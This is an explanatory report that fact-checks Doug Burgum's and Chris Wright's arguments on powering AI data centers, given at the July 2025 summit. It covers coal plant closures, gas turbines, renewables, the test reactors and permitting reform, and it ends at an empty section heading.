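# Doug Burgum and Chris Wright on energy for AI data centers at the July 2025 "Winning the AI Race" summit

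## The July 2025 summit and the secretaries' case for speed

On July 23, 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke about electricity at "Winning the AI Race", a one-day summit in Washington on US AI policy. The data centers that train and run AI models use a great deal of electricity, and technology companies were planning many more of them. In a joint session of about 17 minutes, the two men argued that the United States had to build power plants much faster than it had in recent decades or risk losing its lead in AI to China.

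A few terms recur in the argument. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, the unit used for large power plants and the largest data centers. A plant's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment, while its output is what it produces over time. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity all day produces 24 gigawatt-hours, but a 1 GW solar farm may produce a quarter of that or less. Peak demand means the hours when customers draw the most electricity and the grid is under the most strain. Dispatchable power comes from plants that operators can turn up when needed, such as gas, coal and hydropower. NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before approving a project.

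### The event and the AI Action Plan

The summit took place at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. Its hosts were the All-In podcast, a talk show run by four technology investors, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and tech investors. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described an audience of several hundred, with guests including Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, was also the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and had helped write the policy he was helping to launch on stage. President Trump gave the keynote, his first major speech on AI since returning to office, according to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*.

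The policy was "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the White House had released that morning. It contains more than 90 proposed federal actions. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Sacks wrote it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio over the 180 days Trump had allowed in a January 23 order. Its three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure at home, and diplomacy and security abroad. Energy falls under the second. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's official summary, justifies that pillar by claiming that American energy capacity has "stagnated since the 1970s" while China built out its grid.

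Trump signed three executive orders the same day. According to Marshall IP's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), they cover exports of American AI technology, faster data center construction, and a ban on "woke" language models in federal agencies. He signed at least one at the summit, where a photo in Fortune (2025) shows him holding it up.

On electricity, the plan proposed keeping existing plants from closing early, giving priority to dispatchable sources, and using backup generators at peak demand. It left out solar and wind, although most of the new generation then coming online was solar, Utility Dive noted. Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the provisions within six months to a year, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. Some supporters of the aims doubted that timetable. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise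 Institute, a free-market think tank, told Utility Dive that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone", because the lasting obstacles were in statutes such as NEPA and the Clean Air Act. Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch objected to the aims and called the plan a "thinly-veiled invitation" to the fossil fuel industry.

### Burgum, Wright and their council

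In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Burgum said he grew up in a North Dakota town of 300 people and joined a software startup, Great Plains, which Microsoft later bought. He stayed at Microsoft for seven years and later became governor of North Dakota, a large producer of oil and coal. Wright is an engineer who founded and ran Liberty Energy, a Denver company that fractures wells for oil and gas producers. Burgum's department manages much of the federal government's land and the drilling and mining on it, while Wright's runs the national laboratories.

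Burgum and Wright shared the stage because they also lead the National Energy Dominance Council, which Trump created on February 14, 2025, with the interior secretary as chair and the energy secretary as vice chair. The White House's *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (2025) puts most of the cabinet on the council and gives it largely advisory tasks: recommending an energy strategy, finding ways to speed up permits, and suggesting how closed power plants might reopen. The order gives the council no power to issue permits or spend money on projects.

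Burgum had been making the case for months. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January, he warned that the United States would lose its "AI arms race" with China unless it took full advantage of fossil fuels, as GZERO Media's *Doug Burgum's coal-filled energy plan for AI* reported.

### What the two men argued

Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, an unedited machine transcript, is the fullest published text of the session. It garbles names and misattributes at least one line. It has Burgum saying that nuclear power is not what the country needs in the next 24 months and, immediately afterward, that nuclear is "the single biggest issue I work on". The second remark is almost certainly Wright's. Wording taken from the transcript is therefore approximate, though the overall argument is clear enough.

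One of the hosts began by saying that the United States had about a terawatt (1,000 GW) of generating capacity and might have two by 2040, while China was going from three to eight. Burgum predicted that historians would credit an American victory in the "AI arms race" to Trump's policy of "more energy fast". He said that China had added 94 GW of coal power the year before, and he used Denver to illustrate how much one gigawatt is. He added that China was also building nuclear plants and dams, with "no permitting issues". He concluded, "We can lead in technology, but we haven't been leading on electric production."

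Wright also argued for keeping existing plants open. He said gas, nuclear and coal supply about 75 percent of American electricity and 90 percent "of what matters", meaning power available in any weather. Owners planned to close about 100 GW of plants by 2030, but the administration was stopping most of those closures. After that morning's meetings, Wright thought the country would need more than 100 GW of new power within five to seven years, and that closing 100 GW would cancel the gain from adding 100. When Jason Calacanis, one of the hosts, pressed him on why he was "so down on solar", Wright answered that a source should be judged by what it delivers at peak demand.

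Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, asked how to reassure people who worried about the climate. Wright accepted that people had raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by half and that this warms the planet. He did not rank warming among the world's top five problems, and he credited the largest cuts in emissions so far to cheap gas displacing coal.

Wright then named the obstacles he wanted removed. He said that FERC, the commission that regulates interstate power transmission, had a waiting list full of projects that would never happen, that opponents were using NEPA as "an avenue for lawfare", and that a Biden-era rule would eventually require gas plants to capture their carbon. Without these obstacles, he expected gas to provide most of the new electricity "by far and away". He insisted that he and Burgum were "not here to tell anyone what to build", but this fits poorly with his remarks a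 few minutes earlier about keeping plants open after their owners had decided to close them, since that would dictate what the owners run.

Both men saw nuclear power as a longer-term source of energy. Burgum did not expect it to help in the near term. Wright promised that three reactors with new designs would be running at Idaho National Laboratory by the following summer, and thought the industry would need government help for about ten more years. He also mentioned 16 federal sites for data centers, the first four of which he would announce the next day.

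Palihapitiya complained that he could not easily get gas turbines for a one-gigawatt, $25 billion data center he was planning in Arizona. Burgum began his answer by saying that people should stop using the term "data centers" and adopt Huang's term, "AI factories". He argued that an ordinary data center processes a purchase or an insurance claim, which matters to two or three parties, whereas an AI system manufactures intelligence that anyone can use. The new name presents these buildings as industry that a country needs, like steel mills, and plays down their resemblance to warehouses full of computers.

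On turbines, Burgum said the council was mapping shortages, had discussed the Defense Production Act (which lets a president put certain orders ahead of others at private factories), and was urging manufacturers to expand. Some were "sleeping on the sidelines" because they doubted the demand would come. "If anything, the demand is underestimated," he told them. He invited any developer short of power to call the council, which he said helps people build projects and does not write papers. This is much more hands-on than the advisory body described in Trump's order.

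The last question, from Christian Garrett of the Hill and Valley Forum, was about jobs. Burgum estimated that federal permitting, at two to four years per project, was holding up $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of investment. He predicted a boom in trades jobs, with starting pay of $120,000 in North Dakota. He closed by advising developers to find stranded gas, meaning gas with no pipeline to carry it to market, and build the power plant and data center beside it. This arrangement, called co-location, needs no new pipeline or transmission line, the projects that protesters had learned to block. He argued that the added supply would also hold down other customers' rates.

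The case for speed relies on two factual claims by Burgum. He said that China was adding coal power at a rate of 94 GW a year and that forecasts of American demand were too low.

### China's 94 gigawatts

The coal figure also appears in a separate machine summary, Summify's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, so it is not a transcription error. *When coal won't step aside*, a review by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, found that China began building 94.5 GW of coal plants in 2024. The coal figure is close to that number, but China finished far less capacity that year than it started.

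| China in 2024 | GW |
|---|---|
| Coal plants newly permitted | 66.7 |
| Coal plants on which construction began | 94.5 |
| Coal plants that entered operation | 30.5 |
| Wind and solar capacity added | 356 |

Burgum's figure is about three times the coal capacity that China brought into operation. Completions had fallen from 49.8 GW in 2023. The plants that started construction supply no power yet, but they still matter because CREA expects many of them to come online within two to three years, and Carbon Brief later reported a record rush for new coal in 2025.

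The larger omission is the bottom row of the table. Burgum complained on stage that a newspaper article praising China's solar industry had never mentioned coal, but his own account of what China was building left out wind and solar. Wind and solar plants do produce well below their capacity, so the 356 GW overstates what they supply. As a rough illustration, if the new wind and solar ran at a sixth of capacity and the new coal plants at half, the wind and solar would supply about 59 GW on average and the coal about 15 GW. Wright's objection about peak demand would still apply, and CREA describes the renewables as adding to coal rather than replacing it.

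CREA, which wants China to stop approving coal plants, also doubts that the coal boom reflects how much power China needs. Coal mining companies and energy groups with mines backed more than three quarters of the capacity approved in 2024, and long-term contracts penalize buyers who take less coal power than they agreed to. Carbon Brief found that emissions from China's power sector had been flat or falling since March 2024, while coal plants were being built.

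By the corrected figures, China added about 386 GW of working coal, wind and solar capacity in one year, more than a third of total US capacity by the host's figure. This supports the case for speed better than Burgum's own argument did, but it makes a weaker case for coal than his because coal supplied about a twelfth of the new capacity.

### Was demand underestimated?

A turbine maker that builds a factory for demand that never arrives loses the money, so Burgum was asking manufacturers to take a risk on his forecast. In July 2025 many others also expected demand to grow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory thought data centers' electricity use could triple by 2028. The day before the summit, PJM, which operates the country's largest power grid, announced a record $16 billion bill for securing future supplies, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data centers, according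 to E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*. The consultancy McKinsey forecast growth from 60 GW to between 170 and 220 GW by 2030, a figure that utilities liked to cite, though it covers data centers worldwide. The utilities' trade association conceded that predictions varied dramatically.

In June 2026 Texas had requests to connect 438 GW to the grid, almost 90 percent of them for data centers, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. That is over two fifths of the terawatt the host had given for the entire country. But a request costs much less than a data center, and a developer can ask for power in several places while planning to build in only one. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state. Developers who would not disclose their owners,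 finances and water use could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

Jim Burke, who runs the power producer Vistra, welcomed the scrutiny. He told investors that month that he wanted "to see the queues culled", according to *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026). On a November 6 earnings call, he said connection queues were "overstated across the country", most of all in Texas, and blamed speculation by developers (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra owns about 50 GW of power plants and earns more when electricity is scarce, so Burke had little reason to play down demand.

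He still thought the boom was real. Vistra kept its outlook for demand growth through 2030 at 4 to 6 percent a year in Texas and 2 to 3 percent in PJM, according to Ryder (2026), in *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Over four years that compounds to between 17 and 26 percent in Texas and between 8 and 13 percent in PJM. This is fast for an industry used to flat sales, but far less than the queue would imply. Other executives had also grown cautious. Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*, found utilities that had once touted their data center pipelines now stressing their varied sources of growth.

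Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reported an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas would have no matching generation online by 2030. The secretaries could fairly cite this estimate as evidence of a shortage. It also implies that most of these loads cannot start drawing power on the dates developers have requested, even if the developers fully intend to build them.

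On this evidence, Burgum was right that demand would grow quickly, but the claim that people were underestimating it has little support, and connection requests overestimated it. Wright's 100 GW figure may also be too high, because he seems to have drawn it from conversations that morning at a summit full of people who wanted to build data centers.

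## Keeping plants open and adding new power

Burgum and Wright wanted the government to first stop power plants from closing, then get gas plants built, and later bring in nuclear power. Preventing closures came first because, by Wright's calculation, to add 100 GW while 100 GW closes, developers must build 200 GW, half of it only to replace the closed plants. Keeping a plant open therefore helps as much as building a new one of the same size, without the wait for a turbine or a permit.

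### Wright's sum and the grid reliability report

Both of Wright's figures match the Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), published about two weeks before the summit. The report assumed that 104 GW of capacity would close by 2030, including about 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. It expected demand to grow by 101 GW, about half of it from data centers, and developers to finish 209 GW of new capacity.

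The 209 GW on the way is nominally enough, since by Wright's sum the need is 205 GW on these figures. The department was worried because most of the new capacity was solar (124 GW), wind (32 GW) and batteries (31 GW). It counted only 22 GW as "firm", meaning available whatever the weather. Firm capacity would therefore fall by 82 GW while demand rose by 101 GW.

The department's analysts estimated the effect by simulating the grid hour by hour, using weather from 12 different years, and counting the hours in which supply fell short.

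| Case | Hours of shortfall, average year | Hours of shortfall, worst year |
|---|---|---|
| Current grid | 8.1 | 50 |
| 2030, all announced closures | 817.7 | 1,316 |
| 2030, no closures | 269.9 | 658 |

The department publicized the first two rows as a hundredfold increase in the risk of outages. The last row partly supports Wright, since keeping every plant open would avoid about two thirds of the extra hours, though it would still leave 33 times as many hours as now. The analysts also explained that grid operators would not let demand exceed supply this way. The shortfall represents data centers that could not connect, so the study is more an estimate of how much AI growth the grid could not serve than a forecast of blackouts.

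Critics objected to the model's inputs. St. John reported in *Critics fear Trump will use flawed DOE report to push pro-coal agenda* that only about 50 GW of the closures were confirmed. The owners of the other plants had announced closures but had not started the formal process, and some owners were already postponing closures because demand was rising. The department counted new projects only if they were in the final stages of development. Its data came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a nonprofit that oversees grid reliability, which listed nearly 400 GW of likely additions by 2030, about 50 GW of them fossil-fueled. Wilson Ricks, an energy modeler at Princeton, said the scenarios were "designed around worst-case assumptions" but agreed that the grid faced real risks. Utility Dive reported that Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky utility regulator now at the free-market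 R Street Institute, called the assumptions "near-extreme". Democratic attorneys general also objected, according to Inside EPA's *Critics Challenge DOE Grid Report That Could Boost Coal Emergency Orders* (2025).

The department replied that it had meant to show what would happen if only the most certain projects came online, and called this a "conservative yet realistic baseline". Counting few additions and many closures is sensible for a worst case, but it is hard to call the result realistic. If only the confirmed closures are counted, Wright's 200 GW falls to about 150 GW.

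### The Campbell coal plant

Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to stop plants from closing. It lets the Energy Department order a plant to run during an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which is more than 60 years old, was due to close on May 31, 2025. According to Greene (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*, the department ordered it to stay open eight days earlier and has renewed the order ever since. The department has issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

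Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, had wanted to close the plant as part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040. Estimates of what the orders have cost vary widely. A lawyer for the company told a court in May 2026 that the net cost so far was $43 million, Canary Media reported. That month the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant over a year* (2026) put the cost at $180 million, citing the company's own filings. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by November the company had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. The lawyer's figure presumably subtracts what the plant earned by selling power, which would explain much of the gap. Customers in other states share the bill, and those in Wisconsin faced an estimated $117 million over several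 years, according to *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open* (Kiefer, 2026).

Michigan and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the law covers only imminent emergencies with no other remedy. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3-0 that the department had exceeded its authority, as Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. The judges found that the department's loose definition of an emergency would let it intervene often without legal basis and would unsettle the energy market, according to Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. Greg Wannier, a Sierra Club lawyer, had made much the same objection in July 2025, saying that a forecast for 2030 could not establish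 a present emergency; even a flawless reliability study would therefore have been weak legal support for the orders.

The ruling has not closed the plant. The judges voided only the first order, which had expired a year earlier, and did not tell the company to shut the plant down. In mid-November the department issued a seventh order, which runs through February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). This time the department cited winter storms, according to Dwyer's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026). The Associated Press described the move as defying the court in a story Bridge Michigan ran as *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026), but the department was relying on a new order that no court had yet reviewed.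 Because winter comes every year, the department may struggle to convince the same judges that this is an unforeseen emergency. The environmental groups were considering another challenge.

### Gas turbines

Wright expected gas to supply most of the country's new electricity. The main obstacle was the shortage of turbines, which Palihapitiya had complained about on stage. According to E&E News, a new gas plant started in July 2025 would take at least five years because of supply backlogs. Burgum had set nuclear power aside because it could not help within 24 months, but most new gas plants could not either, unless their developers had already secured turbines.

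The Energy Department's own numbers also fit poorly with Wright's prediction, at least until 2030. They include 20 GW of new gas and 124 GW of new solar. If the gas plants ran at 60 percent of capacity and the solar farms at 25 percent, gas would supply about 12 GW on average and solar about 31 GW. Even if developers finished all 50 GW of fossil-fueled plants on the reliability corporation's longer list, those plants would supply only about as much power as the solar on the department's shorter list.

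### The argument over solar, wind and batteries

Calacanis told Wright that solar was "the cheapest thing you can install" and that batteries made it reliable. Wright replied that all the batteries in the United States could store five minutes of the country's power. He said that wind, solar and batteries had supplied 3 percent of the electricity on PJM's grid at that year's peak. In Texas, he said, wind and solar made up 35 percent of capacity but delivered 8 percent of the power at peak demand.

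The battery figure is a matter of dividing stored energy by average load. American power plants produce roughly 4,300 terawatt-hours a year (4.3 million gigawatt-hours), and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of about 490 GW. The country had about 26 GW of grid batteries at the end of 2024. If they could run for three hours on average, they held 78 gigawatt-hours:

78 GWh ÷ 490 GW ≈ 0.16 hours, or about 10 minutes

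Wright's five minutes was therefore probably too low by about half, but he was right that the answer is in minutes. The test is a strange one, though, because nobody proposes to run the whole country on batteries. Grid operators charge them when power is plentiful and use them for a few hours when it is scarce, and 26 GW is a lot of power at such times. Batteries help much less in a cold spell that lasts for days, since they run down and there may be little surplus power to recharge them. In September 2026 Wright was still using the five-minute figure for running the country on batteries, and Pedretti (2026) remarked in *Energy Pod Log #5* that he did so "as if that were their purpose".

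Wright gave no date for the PJM peak, which matters because solar panels produce nothing before sunrise on a winter morning but can produce a lot on a summer afternoon. The 3 percent share may also reflect how few wind and solar farms the region has. If they make up 5 percent of a grid's capacity, they cannot supply much more than 5 percent of its power, however well they perform.

The Texas figure is more informative because Wright compared delivered power with capacity. But he was describing winter cold spells, which are the most dangerous hours for the Texas grid but not always the hours of highest demand. The state's demand record at the time was set in the heat of August 2023, and solar does well in such weather. *Fact-checking Chris Wright on energy* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025) reports that the Texas grid operator credited the growth of solar with an "uneventful" summer in 2025, and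 that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that solar and batteries had prevented close calls and lowered prices the summer before. When Calacanis objected that Wright was talking about two weeks of the year, Wright replied that those were the weeks that mattered, and recalled that more than 200 people had died in the Texas winter storm of 2021. He had a point, since the department's model also showed that shortages were most likely in winter.

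A peak-hour measure does account for a cost that the price of a solar panel leaves out. A grid needs enough capacity to meet demand in its hardest hour, and a source that produces nothing then doesn't remove the need to build another plant. In June 2025, the investment bank Lazard found that unsubsidized renewables were the cheapest new source of power, though critics faulted its method for leaving out much of the cost of backup. Calacanis was right about the cost of installing solar, but Wright was talking about the cost of running a whole grid.

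A peak-hour measure leaves out the rest of the year, when a solar farm saves fuel that other plants would burn. Safak Yucel of Georgetown University told E&E News that companies invest in renewables for the best return, because they are "cheaper to run". Wright also left out the failures of gas and coal plants. Pipeline outages and frozen coal piles disabled some of them in a December 2022 storm, and PJM now assumes that it can count on less of its gas capacity in winter, Chandler told Utility Dive. The Energy Department's analysts acknowledged that their outage data left out interruptions in fuel supply. Their advice that planners "move beyond exclusively analyzing peak load time periods" also applies to Wright's argument.

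### Limits on wind and solar

Wright said on stage that he was "pro solar" but did not want taxpayers to pay for it. The tax law Trump signed on July 4, 2025 cut the credits for wind and solar, which fits that position. Wright had worked to keep the credits for nuclear power in the same law, arguing that the government had smothered the industry for three decades.

BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast that the law would reduce additions of wind, solar and storage through 2030 by 23 percent, or about 117 GW. That is more than the total capacity of the plants Wright wanted to keep open, although a gigawatt of solar contributes less power to the grid on a winter night than a gigawatt of coal. The forecast implies that developers would still add about 390 GW of these sources, roughly twice what the Energy Department had assumed.

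Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, told E&E News that officials talked about abundance but were "creating scarcity". On the day of the summit, the Energy Department canceled a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, a transmission line that would carry renewable power from the Great Plains to eastern cities. Rob Gramlich, who runs the research firm Grid Strategies, found the AI Action Plan's proposals for getting more out of existing power lines "encouraging", but warned that favoring fossil fuels in the queues for grid connections could distort the market and slow the growth of supply.

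Developers who lose a subsidy can still build, but Burgum's department made building harder by adding requirements for wind and solar projects on federal land. Developers called the requirements a form of sabotage. In an order on August 1, 2025, the department told staff to consider how much capacity a project would provide for the land it used, and singled out wind and solar as "inefficient". The department cited the Energy Department's reliability study in the order, using a document about a power shortage to justify discouraging new power plants.

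Interior halted work on offshore wind farms that already had all their permits. Wright said the government had canceled none of them and had only "suspended" work while it investigated complaints about whales and fisheries, the Washington Examiner reported. He also denied that the freeze made the country a risky place to invest, according to Axios' *DOE's Wright calls offshore wind disruption a unique case* (2025). In September 2025, Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, let work resume on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island. In December, another federal judge, Patti Saris, struck down the administration's general freeze on wind permits.

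A year later, Wright discussed the absence of wind from the administration's plans with Robinson Meyer (Heatmap News, *Transcript*, 2026). Pedretti, who reviews energy podcasts, called his response a "non-answer." Wright acknowledged the tension in backing subsidies for nuclear power but not for renewables, which he thought had received enough help over 30 years. He has argued elsewhere that wind is unreliable at peak demand and unpopular with nearby residents. These may be good reasons not to subsidize a wind farm, but they do not explain why the government should stop a company from finishing one. Trump has been more direct, and in November 2026 he repeated that he would not approve new wind projects. Wright's claim that he and Burgum were "not here to tell anyone what to build" is not true of wind and only partly true of solar.

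### What developers have added

Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new capacity in 2024, and the government's Energy Information Administration forecast a similar share for renewables in 2025. Ben King of the Rhodium Group, a consultancy, told Dabbs and Marshall in October 2025 that wind, solar and batteries had made up 85 to 95 percent of additions over the past three or four years.

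Wind developers were on track to install 10 GW in 2026, the most since 2021, according to Storrow (2026), in *Wind blows by Trump's rants*. They finished Revolution Wind and Vineyard Wind, which together provide 1.5 GW, and SunZia, a 3.6 GW wind and solar project in New Mexico. This does not refute Godfrey, because most of these projects began long before the administration took office, and SunZia took 17 years. If the new limits deter developers, fewer projects will be finished toward the end of the decade. Some developers have avoided the limits by choosing sites that need no federal permit.

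### The test reactors

Wright promised that three advanced reactors would be "critical" at Idaho National Laboratory by the summer of 2026. He was repeating Trump's May 2025 target of at least three reactors by July 4, 2026, though Trump's order did not require all of them to be in Idaho. Four reactors met the deadline. *America built nuclear power in Idaho first. Now it's doing it again* (Spangler, 2026), the laboratory's own account, describes the progress of each.

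| Reactor | Site | Reached criticality in 2026 | Status in early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 | Zero-power test completed |
| Valar Ward 250 | Near Orangeville, Utah | By June 18 | Produced heat on June 21 and electricity on July 1 |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | About July 1 | Zero-power test completed |
| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4 | Zero-power test completed |

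Three of the four were in Idaho, so Wright met the exact terms of his promise. Department of Energy (2026) quotes him as saying, "we have surpassed that ask and delivered four!"

A reactor can be critical without generating electricity. It is critical when each atom that splits causes, on average, exactly one more to split, so the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. In a zero-power test, operators keep that rate so low that the core gives off almost no heat while they check that the fuel and controls behave as predicted. To generate electricity, they must raise the rate until the core is very hot, carry the heat away safely and use it to drive a generator. John Wagner, the laboratory's director, said of the Antares test, "This is not electricity generation." Valar's reactor had produced some electricity, but none of the four was running at full power in early August.

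Supporters of the program make the same distinction. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the clean energy group ClearPath, noted that physicists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942 with "a pile of bricks", and said the new tests were many steps away from commercial power. They valued the program because it gives companies experience and data before they attempt a commercial plant. The companies moved quickly, partly because the Energy Department authorized the tests itself. That authorization covers only noncommercial demonstrations, so a company would normally still need a commercial license to sell power.

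Aalo plans to start a 10-megawatt reactor in 2027 that will power a data center beside it in Idaho, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). A one-gigawatt data center like the one Palihapitiya was planning would need a hundred such reactors.

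## Faster permits and federal land for data centers

Burgum and Wright both blamed federal permitting for much of the delay in building power plants and data centers. Burgum estimated that it was holding up $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of investment but gave no source. *Unlocking US federal permitting*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts the value of projects in the federal permitting process at a similar $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That covers all kinds of large infrastructure, including mines and public transit, so only part of it relates to AI.

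Burgum's word for this money, "stuck", is also too strong, because some of it would be waiting even if every review ran smoothly. McKinsey estimated that $240 billion to $280 billion of projects enter the process each year and that the average dollar spends four to five years there. The total is roughly the product of those two numbers, so cutting a year from the average would reduce it by $240 billion to $280 billion. If reviews took only the two to four years that Burgum mentioned, the total would be about $0.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

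Wright's complaint about "lawfare" has better support. About 30 percent of projects that need an environmental impact statement, the fullest kind of NEPA review, face a lawsuit. According to McKinsey, federal agencies won 80 percent of the NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, but cases that went to appeal took 4.2 years on average. Opponents can therefore delay a project for years with a case they will probably lose. But agencies lost the other 20 percent, and catching those errors is part of what Wright's "process check" should do.

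### Building on top of the gas

Burgum said opponents of energy development had "weaponized" linear infrastructure, meaning pipelines and power lines. These lines cross many properties, streams and jurisdictions, so a dispute over one stretch can hold up the rest. The oil and gas lobby's favorite example is the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas from West Virginia to Virginia. Its developers proposed it in 2014 and finished it in 2024, after six years of delays and lawsuits, while the cost rose from $3.5 billion to $9.6 billion, according to API's *Iconic Landmarks Took Years Now Energy Projects Take Decades* (2026).

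For this reason, Burgum recommended building data centers next to stranded gas, and suggested the Marcellus field in Appalachia, the Permian in Texas and New Mexico, and the Bakken in North Dakota, his home state. A developer who does this needs no FERC approval for an interstate pipeline and no permits for a long transmission line. NEPA applies only when a federal agency acts, for instance by issuing a permit or leasing land, so a project on private land with its own power may avoid it.

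The developer would still need an air pollution permit for the power plant and, in most places, local approval for the buildings and the water supply. Co-location also doesn't ease the shortage of gas turbines, and a data center with no grid connection needs spare generators in case its own plant breaks down. Following Burgum's advice avoids the permits that have caused some of the worst delays, but it suits only companies willing to run a power plant in a remote place.

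### The permitting order and NEPA

For everyone else, the administration wanted to shorten the reviews. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which Trump signed on the day of the summit, defines a data center project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt) of demand for AI work. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- It adds more than 100 megawatts of demand.
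- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center that fits the definition automatically passes the first test, so the $500 million threshold matters mainly for suppliers, such as a turbine factory or a gas pipeline. The order's list of eligible power equipment covers gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, but does not mention wind or solar.

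Trump gave agencies ten days to identify categorical exclusions that could cover these projects, and told them to work on new ones. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that, in an agency's judgment, normally have no significant effect on the environment, so the agency can approve them without writing an environmental assessment or an impact statement. Under the order, agencies also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

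The order also promotes FAST-41, a process that Congress created in 2015. Agencies set a timetable for a project's federal reviews and publish it on a public dashboard, and opponents have two years to sue instead of six. McKinsey reports that projects in the program get decisions nearly 18 months sooner than others. Participation is voluntary, so part of the gap may reflect which developers choose to join.

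Trump's order asked the Army only to review, within 180 days, whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for filling wetlands and streams. Developers generally need a permit for this work under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. With a nationwide permit, the Army approves a whole class of projects in advance, so developers who meet the conditions don't have to wait for an individual decision.

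The Supreme Court had already narrowed NEPA in *Seven County* in May 2025. An appeals court had faulted federal regulators for approving an oil railway in Utah without fully studying the drilling and refining it might encourage. The justices reversed that decision, ruling that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies on how much to examine. Epifani (2025), of ClearPath, noted that the court had reaffirmed NEPA as a procedural law that does not dictate outcomes. This is close to Wright's "process check", so much of what he argued for at the July summit was already law.

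Of these changes, the court ruling is binding and FAST-41 is in use. The first data center project to get FAST-41 coverage was an expansion in Richmond by QTS, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). But the think tank found no measurable reduction in permitting times attributable to the plan by late August 2026. It attributed this to how hard it has become to build in America and did not fault the administration, which is generous given that the plan was meant to make building easier.

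### Public notice and lawsuits

Environmentalists objected most to the loss of public notice. Inside Climate News' *Trump’s AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* reported that a nationwide water permit would let companies build data centers without first telling residents about the effects on local water. Alys Campaigne of the Southern Environmental Law Center told E&E News that southern communities were clamoring for more information about AI infrastructure, "not less", because they were worried about their health, water and electricity costs.

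The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supported the plan and had asked for much of it. In March 2025 it had called for an overhaul of NEPA and quicker water permits. It also wanted to shorten the deadline for suing over energy permits from six years to five months, which would leave residents little time to learn about a project, find a lawyer and prepare a case. Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, which has less at stake, also supported the exclusions. She said that going through data "at a human pace can be very slow" and suggested that agencies use AI tools to speed up reviews.

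James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expected the exclusions to help but said they were no "silver bullet that gets you out of NEPA review". Opponents can still sue, he said, arguing that a data center's effects are significant enough to require a full review, and a court "is going to make its own interpretation". He added that the *Seven County* ruling improves the government's odds in many such cases. He also saw a contradiction in the administration's approach, because agencies usually set out exclusions in their NEPA regulations and the Energy Department had just rescinded its own.

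Sidley's *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers* notes that rewriting other environmental rules may require public comment and invite further lawsuits. The Data Center Coalition wanted Congress to act on permitting, and corporate chief executives were still lobbying for a permitting bill in 2026, according to Business Roundtable's *Ready, Set, Let’s Build*.

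### Connections to the grid

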